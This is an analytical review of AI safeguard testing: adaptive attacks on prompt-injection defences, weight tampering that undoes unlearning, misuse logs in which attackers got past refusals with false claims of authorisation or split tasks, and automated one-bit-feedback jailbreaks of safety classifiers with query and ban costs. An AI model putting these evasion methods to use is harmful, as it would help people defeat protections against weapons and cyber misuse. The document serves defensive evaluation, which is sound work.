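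An attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded in 76 per cent of cases against an agent running on Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. The attacker had by chance found texts that took effect in the real run but not in the check. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker MELON's paper and code, the success rate rose to 95 per cent.

Knowledge of the defence therefore cut the attacker's failures from 24 per cent of cases to 5, which is a large gain. A critic who thinks it unrealistic that attackers read research papers could reject that second result, but persistence alone still beat the defence about three times in four. The objection isn't very strong anyway, because MELON's paper is public. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies tell their human testers about every defence in the system.

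### Whether a model has forgotten

Modifying a model's weights looks even less like what a customer does. It is most clearly useful as a test in the dispute over unlearning, which is about whether a model has lost some knowledge or just no longer reproduces it in its answers.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological, chemical and cyber weapons, along with a method for making a model unlearn that knowledge. The method was intended for closed models. A provider would apply it before deploying the model, and customers would see only the answers and their probabilities. When applied to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, it reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

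Li and colleagues claimed that an unlearned model is safer than one that merely refuses, because even after a jailbreak it lacks the hazardous knowledge. They also claimed that their method did more than hide information superficially, since simple classifiers, called probes, did only slightly better than chance when trained to read the right answer from the model's internal state. Then they ran GCG on one biology question and one cybersecurity question. It got answers from an ordinary 34-billion-parameter model in under 50 steps, while the unlearned version was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. They described this experiment as qualitative, and two questions are too few to support much.

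The claim about jailbreaks concerns customers, but the claim about hiding concerns what is in the weights, so a test that never touches the weights can't settle it. A model that has forgotten the answers and a model that has learned to garble them will both score badly on the questions. Researchers still use that score to measure forgetting. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) does so when it compares a new method with the WMDP method, which later papers test under the name RMU.

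In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues attacked a version of Zephyr-7B that had undergone RMU, using full control of the model. They acknowledge that RMU assumed an attacker with only black-box access. Under Carlini and colleagues' rule, most of their attacks therefore could not refute the claim that RMU keeps customers from extracting the knowledge. They could refute the claim that RMU removed the knowledge from the weights, but only if they recovered old knowledge without teaching the model anything new. For this reason, the researchers either left the weights unchanged or retrained the model on a handful of examples or on material with little connection to the questions.

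| State of the model | Accuracy on the biology questions |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.4% |
| After RMU | 29.9% |
| After RMU, then retraining on ten unrelated biology examples | 61.6% |
| After RMU, with altered internal activations and unchanged weights | 64.7% |
| After RMU, with a specially designed piece of text before each question | 53.9% |

Ten examples that don't contain the answers cannot have taught the model enough hazardous biology to raise its score by 30 percentage points, so the knowledge must have survived in the weights. When Łucki and colleagues trained another copy of Zephyr only to refuse such questions, ten examples brought its score back to 57 per cent. Unlearning gave no more protection than refusal training against this kind of attacker, and arguably a little less.

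Łucki and colleagues describe a test by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger that addresses the same worry in another way. Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then asked about other removed facts that could not be inferred from the first set. If those facts come back too, the retraining can't have supplied them. RMU and two other unlearning methods failed this test.

Li and colleagues' probing result held up. Łucki and colleagues also tried to read answers directly from RMU's internal state and got 31.8 per cent, hardly better than asking the model. Li and colleagues had gone beyond their own threat model by checking the weights, which they didn't need to do for a claim about customers, but they used a weak test. Testers with access to a model's internals can still be falsely reassured if they don't attack it hard enough.

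Jai Doshi and Asa Cooper Stickland tested RMU and another method with black-box techniques available to customers, such as putting worked examples in the prompt. Łucki and colleagues write in one place that Doshi and Stickland recovered moderate amounts of the knowledge, and in another that the attempt failed. On either account, people limited to prompts recovered much less than people with the weights, which is roughly what Li and colleagues had promised a provider.

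But the last row of the table counts against that promise, because it shows that a prompt alone can extract knowledge from an unlearned model. RMU adds noise to the model's internal state when it detects a hazardous topic. The noise interferes with standard GCG, so GCG's earlier failure was partly a failure of the test. Łucki and colleagues adapted the attack and found text that worked across the question set, although they had tuned it on only six questions. They needed the weights to find the text, but anyone could then have typed it. The experiment doesn't show whether a customer without the weights could ever find such a prompt.

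A recovered score also does not mean that the model has become useful to a criminal. To score a question, Łucki and colleagues took whichever of the four options the model rated most probable, even if the model would have written nonsense when asked to reply. Some of their prompts did restore the model's ability to hold a conversation, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The experiments show that knowledge remained in the model, but they did not measure how much it would help a criminal.

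### Using tampering to predict prompts

The unlearning dispute suggests that tampering can reveal weaknesses that attackers will later find with prompts. Knowing how often this happens would be more useful.

In principle, tampering with a model's weights gives an upper bound on what a customer's attack could achieve, because the best attack available to someone with the weights is at least as good as the best one available to a customer. But testers measure only the attacks they run, not the best possible ones, and clumsy tampering can do worse than a clever prompt. Only experiments can show whether tampering gives a reliable upper bound in practice.

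Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to one version of Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta. They saved eight snapshots per method during training and added one model released by others, for a total of 65 models. They ran five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering on each, and recorded how far accuracy on the WMDP biology questions recovered.

The better of two kinds of retraining did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. To make the test harder, colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a private prompt attack that the rest of the team could not see. Retraining matched or beat it on 60 models. Retraining therefore usually set a ceiling on what prompt attacks achieved, but did so less often for the private attack, which most resembled an unexpected attack.

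The strongest attack can set an upper limit on how much knowledge is recovered without being the best predictor of how other attacks will do. Gentler kinds of tampering, such as deleting the least important 15 per cent of the weights or retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text, recovered less knowledge, but their results followed those of the private attack more closely from model to model. Che and colleagues also used the results of four attacks to predict the worst result from any other prompt attack. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and rose modestly, to 0.83, when some could be tampering.

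Tampering also saves testers effort. One step of retraining on 64 passages raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods, while GCG had to run the model between 5,120 and 25,600 times in the same study. A developer can therefore use tampering to find out quickly, and with little compute, whether its unlearning is superficial, regardless of who the eventual attacker is.

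The evidence is narrower than it looks, because all 65 models descend from one base model and snapshots from a single training run resemble one another. Tampering results on the WMDP questions were also a poor predictor of performance on a separate biology test from the Institute. Che and colleagues repeated the work on nine other models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Retraining again tended to work better than prompts, but they found no clear correlation between the success of the two, which may be because nine models are too few. The success of tampering did correlate well with that of a commercial attack that spreads its request over several messages. Tampering is a promising but unproven way to predict jailbreaks in general.

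### How far the ceiling is from the risk

Even a ceiling that holds may be much too high. These are four of the results from Che and colleagues, using the best snapshot of each method:

| Unlearning method | Accuracy before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
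| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |

(On the original model, a prompt beat tampering, which is the failure of the ceiling in miniature.)

Against representation rerouting, five prompt attacks recovered 2 percentage points between them, while tampering recovered 40. If those five are a fair sample of what customers might try, a provider that relied on the tampering figure would reject a method that works. Two of the five used gradients, so ordinary customers might recover even less. For an open-weight model, however, the risk is the 66 per cent reached with tampering, and the prompt results hardly matter.

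The prompt figures may be too low. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, including Circuit Breakers, which uses representation rerouting to make models resist harmful requests. Their trained attacker succeeded on every request without changing the model's weights. RMU, another unlearning method, had looked immune to GCG until Łucki and colleagues adapted the attack. These results don't establish the true figure for rerouting as an unlearning method, because the first concerns a different task and the second a different method, but they make it risky to treat 28 per cent as the worst that prompts could do.

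A demonstration also doesn't show how much effort an attack takes. It proves that some attack exists, whether finding it took an afternoon or a year. Counts of queries and training steps help a little, but they leave out the skilled work of designing the attack, which in these papers came from some of the most experienced people in the field. Other people can use a published method with much less effort, so the effort its inventors spent isn't a safe guide to what later attackers would need either.

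Rando and colleagues argue that defences for language models are hard to compare because attackers no longer work under a shared limit. This should trouble those who defend testing against the strongest attacker more than it troubles their critics. Two of the group, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, also worked on the attack on the twelve defences. Tests on image classifiers limited how much an attacker could change the pixels. Nobody expected real attackers to obey that limit, but it gave every defence the same test, so one that kept 47 per cent accuracy was plainly better than one that kept none. With language models, researchers let the attacker write anything, and often let them retrain the model or delete parts of it as well.

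Rando and colleagues point out that letting the attacker retrain the model would have made no sense for image classifiers, since the attacker could just train the classifier to be wrong. It makes sense for language models because the attacker wants information out of them and doesn't care if they become worse at everything else. But with so few limits on the attacker, it is hard to tell which of two defences is better. If both eventually fail, the result doesn't show whether one made the attack ten times harder. Rando and colleagues suggest that scientific work should go back to narrow, well-defined problems, even artificial ones, on which people can measure progress.

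The comparison of seven defences on AgentDojo shows how limiting the attacker's queries can help. Nasr and colleagues warn that their results for the twelve defences are not generally comparable, since they followed each original paper's own tests. The seven can be compared because each faced the same attack on the same tasks, with at most 800 queries. On Gemini, PIGuard limited the attacker's success rate to 71 per cent and more than tripled the median number of queries, while Spotlighting had almost no effect. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74 to 39 per cent. A buyer would want to know all of this, and most of it emerged only because the researchers limited an attacker whose budget, in principle, they did not want to restrict.

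## What people who misuse AI systems have been seen to do

Apruzzese and colleagues argued in 2022 that real attackers work by guessing. They could study finished phishing pages but couldn't watch the phishers make them. People who misuse language models leave better evidence because they have to type what they want. Investigators have recovered some of these prompts from attackers' computers, and AI companies can read the requests made by customers they later banned.

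### Prompts from attackers' own machines

Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini keep logs of users' prompts on the computers that run them. In August 2026 Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, published an analysis of logs from people most of whom seemed to be engaged in crime or unauthorised hacking. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios for *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* that these people had exposed the logs online through their own security mistakes.

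Talos found that most of the time, an actor claimed to be allowed to do something and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks. Some actors said they owned the equipment they were targeting. Others described the work as a capture-the-flag contest, in which hackers attack practice systems, or as a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Some saved a standing authorisation in the assistant's memory so they wouldn't have to repeat the claim every session. Splitting a job across several sessions also worked, because each piece looked harmless. The makers of a hacking toolkit called Hephaestus got a similar effect by using neutral words.

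One actor wanted to email a huge collection of old addresses to find out which still worked. The model at first called the plan "phishing-adjacent" because many recipients had never signed up to the website named in the message. The actor then claimed that these recipients had once been members. The model accepted this without evidence and supplied an innocent explanation for file names that suggested the addresses came from other companies.

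Models sometimes refused. One refused an operator's request to run somebody else's exploit against a live website without written authorisation, but in other sessions the same operator claimed to own a site and got help attacking its passwords. Another actor, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, was building software to knock websites offline. The model began to refuse only after it had supplied the basic tools.

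A Spanish-speaking actor met firmer resistance while looking for weaknesses in small apps that run inside Telegram, a messaging service. The actor spent a long time trying to persuade one model, then switched to an uncensored one, which did the work without objection. The actor's AI agent then copied one app's database, including records of more than 1,300 users. Uncensored models are usually open-weight models that somebody has modified to remove refusals, so this actor may have benefited from weight modification without knowing how to do it.

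It is debatable whether all of this counts as breaking a safeguard, because many of the requests would have been proper if the claims behind them had been true. Talos also found someone who appeared to be a legitimate bug hunter, with written limits on what to test and more than 40 catalogued findings, and the model helped that person without difficulty. A model that sees only text has little evidence to tell such a customer from an impostor. Training it to withstand gradient-based attacks would not change that, though checking customers' identities might.

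Talos judged that skill made a large difference to what people achieved. Beginners generally got something that worked but couldn't improve it. A French-speaking actor whom Talos rated a novice-to-intermediate programmer did rather better, turning public research on a known flaw into a tool that collected passwords and code from 54 systems. Skilled actors built much more effective tools, some of which found previously unreported flaws.

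### The access and skill of banned customers

Anthropic (2025), the company that makes Claude, described criminals with few technical skills using AI to develop ransomware, which would once have taken years of training. Its later figures suggest that an actor's skill is a poor guide to the danger they pose. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score based on who the actor was, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation (0.28²).

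This is compatible with what Talos found, because Talos judged the quality of the actors' work, whereas an unskilled person can get a high risk score if the model did most of the work. Neither assessment measures how hard it was to get past the safeguards. Still, 80 per cent of the actors had misused Claude Code, a product anyone can buy, and those who used only the chat interface or the API were about equally risky.

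Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives more detail about access. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and Anthropic warns that it picked notable cases, which are not typical of misuse. These are five of them:

| Actor | Access to Claude | Skill and resources | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktivist attacking European political parties and media | Stolen API keys | One person, who built custom tools with AI | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
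| Iranian developer of surveillance malware | Free accounts under 16 separate organisations | Built and tested working tools with Claude's help | Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests, but was less consistent when the actor split up the work |
| Weapons group in northern Yemen | Claude Code, with the work split across sessions | Existing expertise and rocket hardware | Safeguards blocked many requests but not all, and a test rocket apparently failed |
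| Researcher planning bird flu experiments | A rented US server and a privacy-focused email service | Working scientist | Classifiers confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Platform reselling AI access to virologists | Resellers and fake accounts, with traffic sent through the US | Software developers serving working scientists | Claude's classifier blocked requests, and the platform sent them to a competitor's model |

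All of these people had the same access as a customer, although many had no right to it. After stealing API keys from an AI supplier, one Russian-speaking criminal also tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but all of them failed.

Google and OpenAI describe similar behaviour. State-backed groups from China, Iran, Russia and North Korea misused Google's Gemini in 2025. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* mentions actors who posed as students in capture-the-flag contests, much as actors in Talos's logs did. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that actors were adding AI to their existing ways of working and increasingly using several companies' models. Some misuse hardly requires a jailbreak. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a Russian influence operation that had mostly used ChatGPT to write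 progress reports for superiors. There is little reason for a model to refuse such a request unless the user's identity is known.

The most systematic attackers in these records were companies trying to copy a model by training their own on its answers. Google (2026) said in February that it had not seen state-backed hacking groups attack frontier models directly, but had seen frequent attempts by private firms to extract them. Anthropic describes an AI developer that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would make it reveal its hidden reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, and the developer used the successful ones in a larger campaign. It had no access to Claude's gradients, but it adapted its attack to a particular defence and sent far more queries than the critics usually consider realistic.

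### What people do when a safeguard holds

The biological cases show what people did when persuasion couldn't get them past a safeguard. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better able to evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to the reselling platform in the table, which served dozens of life-science researchers, some of them linked to military institutions. The platform's developers knew that their customers disliked being refused, so they used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. They also wrote a software test that failed if a forbidden prompt reached Claude.

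Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The classifier worked in a narrow sense, and nobody in the case described found a jailbreak for it. Whether it made anyone safer depends mainly on how much the other model helped, which Anthropic doesn't report.

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with two older, weaker models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because classifiers on stronger models blocked the subject. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical and much less valuable than a stronger model's would have been. Classifiers on some of one provider's models therefore gave partial protection against a patient person with scientific training.

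In these cases, people who met resistance tended to look for an easier way to get the same result, such as splitting the task or using another model. This behavior fits the critics' economic argument better than the idea of a contest between attackers and a single model. A test that measures only how hard one safeguard is to break can therefore overstate the protection it gives, even if the attacker in the test is realistic.

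### Tests that imitate an unskilled attacker

Records of misuse can't provide a reliable failure rate, because nobody knows how many people tried something harmful and gave up. Controlled tests can measure the rate for a chosen set of requests. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, through the developer's official API, without working with the weights directly. The model refused every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

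They then tried three attacks that they considered within reach of someone with little skill:

| Attack | Access needed | Attacker's time | Requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak | Ordinary prompts | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of authority | Ordinary prompts and the system prompt | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefilled response | Ordinary prompts, the system prompt and the start of the model's reply | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

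Someone had posted the public jailbreak on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on the new model unchanged. The times for the other two attacks are less certain, because people who break models for a living may misjudge how long a beginner would take. Those attacks also needed controls that API customers have but chat users generally lack. Neither caveat applies to the public jailbreak, which a beginner could copy.

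The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. This partly addresses the concern from the unlearning experiments that a model may give answers that look dangerous but are wrong, though it doesn't establish that the answers would bring anyone closer to a working weapon.

In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco researchers Conley and Chang (2026) tested the effect of persistence by sending 30,090 single prompts to 15 closed models and making 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could respond to the model's answers. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2.2 per cent of the single prompts succeeded, compared with 11.2 per cent of the multi-turn attacks. The success rate rose from 2.7 to 24.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 18.1 to 73.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. These results suggest that Wang and colleagues were right to ask researchers to give priority to multi-turn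 attacks.

Multi-turn attacks succeeded less often than single prompts against all three Amazon models in the test, though, by 34.7 percentage points in one case. Switching on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of the same multi-turn attacks by 44.8 points. A developer's choices can evidently matter as much as the attacker's strength.

Critics could fairly object that Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and account checks of a finished product. Many of the failures also involved things like profanity and hate speech, so the averages are a poor guide to how often someone could get help with a weapon. Talos's logs partly address the first objection, because they come from commercial products in use, but they don't address the second.

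FAR.AI's later work shows that some models are much harder to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be jailbroken for far less.

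The critics therefore seem right that the usual attacker relies on excuses and persistence and has little need for gradients. But such attackers can still defeat some safeguards. Text copied from social media got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's refusal training, so showing that a white-box attack also works would add little. The choice of attacker matters more for a model like Claude Fable 5, which withstood every attack FAR.AI tried. If researchers broke it using its weights, that might be the only evidence of a weakness, and readers would have good reason to ask who else could do the same.

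### Who is missing from the records

Talos's logs come from people careless enough to expose them, so they probably underrepresent competent criminals and make the average attacker look less skilled than he is. The logs may also exaggerate how often simple persuasion works, because someone whom a model refused at once would have less reason to keep using it and would leave a shorter log. Talos doesn't give a refusal rate that would help settle this.

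AI companies' reports cover only people they caught, and only some of those. Guru and colleagues used only accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques, so an actor who asked a few well-disguised questions would be unlikely to appear. OpenAI might not have detected the Russian influence operation if its staff had been more careful. They saved effort by writing their internal reports with ChatGPT, and Darren Linvill, who studies such operations at Clemson University, said in KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that this shortcut "helped get them caught".

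CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the Russian staff also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without having caused them. Even a complete set of prompts can therefore mislead investigators, who have to check what users achieved as well as what they claimed.

The largest gap in company reports is work done outside the company's servers. Someone who computes gradients on an open-weight model uses their own hardware, and a hosted service receives only the finished prompt. Someone who uses the open model for the whole task sends the service nothing. Anthropic saw part of this when it investigated a Chinese researcher who was building software to plan attacks on air defences and running a private model alongside Claude. If the researcher had used only the private model, Anthropic would have had no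 case to report. The absence of gradient-based attacks from company reports is therefore weaker evidence that people don't use them than their absence from Talos's logs, where a long string of machine-generated gibberish would probably have stood out.

Simple persuasion is also unusually likely to work on a model for cybercrime requests. Security professionals legitimately attack systems every day, so a model that refused every such request would be useless to them, and criminals can give the same explanations. Criminals can also run the code at once and ask for corrections if it fails. Somebody trying to make a biological weapon would have fewer plausible excuses for the most dangerous requests and would find it much harder to tell whether an answer was right.

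Anthropic designed its biological classifier mainly to stop novices from recreating known weapons, but all five of its published cases involve working scientists. Anthropic does not accuse them of intending harm, and in three cases their work went largely unimpeded because the classifier was not meant to block it. The cases show that trained people will evade controls to get these models, but they provide almost no evidence about how a novice trying to make a weapon would behave or how far that novice would get.

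The records also contain little evidence of what a determined state could do. The hackers behind one Russian espionage campaign, whom Anthropic links to the group known as Midnight Blizzard, used Claude in every stage of their operations against more than 20 organisations. They wanted help breaking into other people's systems, and the ordinary product was good enough for that. A state that wanted something the ordinary product would not provide might put far more effort into defeating the safeguard, as the developer with its 12,000 techniques did to obtain Claude's reasoning.

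## Whether attackers can query a live system without limit

The developer that tried to extract Claude's hidden reasoning sent more than 12,000 requests. Wang and colleagues, who want attacks on hosted models to assume limited queries, would probably consider that a generous limit. The strongest published attack on Anthropic's safeguards used about 55 times as many, and the researchers who ran it had accounts exempt from bans. Most tests leave out the parts of the service that determine whether a real attacker could send that many requests.

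### What limits the number of attempts

Price is the simplest limit, because API customers generally pay for what they send. Rate limits cap how many requests an account can make in a minute or a day. A provider may also ban an account if its classifiers flag too many of the account's requests, and identity checks make it harder for a banned customer to open another. The provider can also patch a safeguard once it learns that an attack works, which may force the attacker to start again.

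None of these measures does much alone. A ban won't stop someone who can open another account in five minutes, and a rate limit only slows the attack. If an attack needs 800,000 queries and the service allows 50 a minute (an invented figure), a single account would take about 11 days. The delay helps only if the provider notices the flags and acts on them in that time.

Tests usually account for the price of queries, since researchers have to pay for them and often count them, but they usually leave out bans, identity checks and patching. Nasr and colleagues, for example, stopped their evolving attack after 800 queries per case, but did not penalize failed attempts. Researchers who attack a copy on their own machines leave out every limit. Companies also leave out some safeguards when they want to measure one layer of protection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests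 on the model without all the safeguards that surround it in production, and warns that those safeguards make jailbreaking much harder.

Researchers have sensible reasons for testing this way. If a provider banned them halfway through, or changed its classifier between two attacks, they would learn little about how easy the classifier is to fool. But their results apply to the classifier alone, and anyone who wants to know about the service has to account for the limits that the tests left out.

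### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented case is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which run alongside Claude mainly to block help with biological weapons. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of what is allowed and forbidden, which Anthropic uses to generate training examples.

Testers attacked an early version of the system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) for an estimated 3,000 hours. None of them found a universal jailbreak that drew out answers as detailed as an unguarded model's on most of the questions. Each question had a list of topics that a useful answer would cover, and an answer had to address a minimum number of them to count. Graders also had to consider whether it showed technical understanding and offered concrete steps, so a vague reply that only sounded dangerous should not have counted.

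Anthropic then opened a later version to the public for seven days and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats, or roughly 80 an hour. Four people extracted harmful answers to the eight target questions, and one of them had a fully universal jailbreak.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, accept that such an exercise may represent attackers of low to medium sophistication well. But they warn that it could severely overestimate security against more sophisticated ones, because people working against a deadline may not build the tools that a patient attacker would.

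*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system. It adds probes of the model's internal state and classifiers that assess a request and its answer together. It also screens in two stages, running the more compute-intensive check only on exchanges that the first stage flags as suspicious. Freelance testers recruited through the bug-bounty company HackerOne attacked various versions, as did FAR.AI and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies.

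### Breaking the classifiers with one bit of feedback

In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Oxford published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, which describes an automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers and the one that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. The attack needs only black-box access. The attacker sends a request and learns whether the service flagged it, which is one bit of information. The attack doesn't use gradients or confidence scores, and it doesn't start from a jailbreak of the classifier that a person has already found.

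One bit of feedback per attempt is normally too little to guide an attack. Nearly every early attempt against a good classifier fails, so the attacker can't tell whether the latest change helped. Davies and colleagues found a way to get a useful signal from these answers, though they withheld some details, their code and the successful prompts. They developed each attack on very few questions, and it then worked on questions they hadn't used to develop it.

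| | Anthropic's classifiers, guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenAI's input classifier, guarding GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | 27 November 2025 | 6–7 November 2025 |
| Queries to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5%, or 68% with basic follow-up prompting | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 tries at each question | 39.9%, or 80.4% with follow-up prompting | 94.3% |

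The scores measure how many of the expected technical details an answer contained, so 68 per cent doesn't mean that 68 per cent of requests succeeded. The averages also leave out attempts that the classifier blocked or the model refused, and they fall when those attempts are included. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a summary for general readers, gives the same averages without this qualification. The scores in the two columns come from different questions, so they can't show which company's classifier was better.

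Price clearly wasn't much of an obstacle, since a query cost about a twentieth of a US cent against Anthropic and about half that against OpenAI. Speed apparently wasn't either. If the OpenAI dates cover the whole run, the attack averaged more than four queries a second.

The classifiers did make the attack longer. Davies and colleagues also attacked a simple classifier they had built by prompting GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and those runs took 25,000 to 30,000 queries. Attacks on the commercial systems took more than 20 times as many. The attack on Anthropic's system alone used more than twice as many queries as there were chats in the public challenge, which may be why a program succeeded where so many people had failed.

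The $330 also leaves out most of the human work. Davies and colleagues spent months developing the method. After watching experienced engineers try to rebuild it from the public paper, they concluded that this would take substantial further research. According to UK AISI, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the Institute's help. The attack dealt only with the classifiers, so the researchers added a simple human-found jailbreak to stop the main model from refusing. They say such jailbreaks are much easier to find.

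Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme. But Davies and colleagues note that Anthropic built the classifiers to resist people with less skill, less time and fewer queries. They do not claim to have shown that such people can bypass the classifiers.

### What the flags would cost

The paper reports that the attack raises many flags but doesn't give the number. Davies and colleagues expect that repeated flags would probably have led to bans on standard accounts.

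Suppose an attack needs Q queries, the service flags a share f of them, and it closes an account after k flags. The attack produces Qf flags in all, so it uses up about

Qf / k accounts.

The values of Q below come from the paper, but the values of f and k are invented because neither the paper nor the companies' published descriptions of these tests include them.

| Share flagged, f (invented) | Flags before closure, k (invented) | Accounts used against Anthropic, Q = 660,000 | Accounts used against OpenAI, Q = 800,000 |
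|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 33,000 | 40,000 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 330 | 400 |
| 5% | 10 | 3,300 | 4,000 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 33 | 40 |

If a usable account cost $5 (another invented figure), accounts would cost more than queries in every row but the last. In the first row, accounts at Anthropic would cost $165,000, 500 times as much as the queries. An attacker who can't afford that might still succeed if the provider is slow to close accounts. The Iranian malware developer in Anthropic's case reports had accounts under 16 organisations. To finish this attack with one account at each, he would have had to send about 41,000 queries per account. At a flag rate of 50 per cent, Anthropic would have had to overlook more than 20,000 flags on each account.

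The attacker would naturally like f to be small, but feedback of one bit makes that difficult. If the service flags everything, or nothing, its answers carry no information. On average an answer carries at most

H(f) = −f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂ (1 − f) bits,

which is 1 bit when f is 50 per cent and only about 0.08 when f is 1 per cent. Even a perfectly efficient search would therefore need about 12 times as many queries at the lower rate. Total flags would fall to about a quarter, although the flag rate had fallen to a fiftieth. A real search is much less efficient than this, so the calculation is only a guide, but it suggests why an attacker who learns from being blocked can't easily avoid being blocked often.

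The formula understates what the attack requires in one respect, because it treats the accounts as unconnected. A provider might link them through payment details, network addresses or similar prompts, and close hundreds at once. The formula is also an incomplete measure of safety, because closing an account doesn't erase the attacker's progress, which is stored on his own computer, and he only has to finish once. After that, he can use the result on new questions, or give it to someone who has never been flagged, until the provider patches the classifier.

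Davies and colleagues conclude that a provider can't rely on judging each interaction separately. They recommend looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions, either as they happen or afterwards, which they call batch-level monitoring. They would accept that some individual attacks will get through and design the whole system to withstand them. Their position is close to that of the critics, who have long complained that tests of an isolated model ignore the layers around it, even though Davies and colleagues themselves broke two of the best classifiers available.

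Preliminary findings from Anthropic suggest that better classifiers could help too. Probes may resist this attack better than classifiers that read text, and training a classifier on successful attack prompts may help it recognise new ones. Switching at random between two similar classifiers may also help, even if each is vulnerable alone. This is plausible because the attack assumes that the same request always gets the same answer, and Davies and colleagues did not test it on classifiers whose answers vary a lot.

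UK AISI told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication, and in that time they reproduced it and began work on countermeasures. By July 2026, OpenAI was describing automated systems that look across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single moment would reveal. It doesn't say how many flags those systems tolerate, probably rightly, so outsiders still don't know k.

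### Developing the attack somewhere else

The number of queries an attacker can send to the target would matter much less if the attacker could practise on another system first. Boreiko and colleagues had already transferred jailbreaks from open models to commercial ones, but a modern service also has classifiers that check its model's inputs and outputs. McKenzie and colleagues tested whether an attack could get past all of these layers.

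They built their own service from open models so that they could measure each part. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small Chinese model, answered the questions, while one copy of Google's Gemma 2 checked the requests and another checked the answers. They set the checks strictly enough to reject 15 per cent of harmless requests. This strictness would be impractical for most products and favoured the defence. An existing persuasion attack, which rewords each request up to 40 times, failed on every request in ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful questions about weapons.

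STACK, an attack by McKenzie and colleagues that targets the layers in turn, succeeded on 71 per cent of the same requests. It was a black-box attack, though the attacker could tell which layer had blocked a request. That was realistic in 2025, when the interface to Claude Opus 4 showed this information and an attacker could work it out for GPT-5 by comparing responses. McKenzie and colleagues advise providers to make all refusals look alike, and to run every check even after a request fails one, so that response times don't reveal which layer blocked the request.

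The 71 per cent result is still open to the objection about queries. The published settings imply about 260,000 checks of the input classifier for a single run of one stage (1,024 rounds, with 16 candidates tried on 16 requests in each), and the researchers made 20 such runs with nobody watching for abuse. Renting the processors cost about $1,000, not counting earlier experiments with different settings. On a commercial service, an attacker using this method would face the same bans as one using Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

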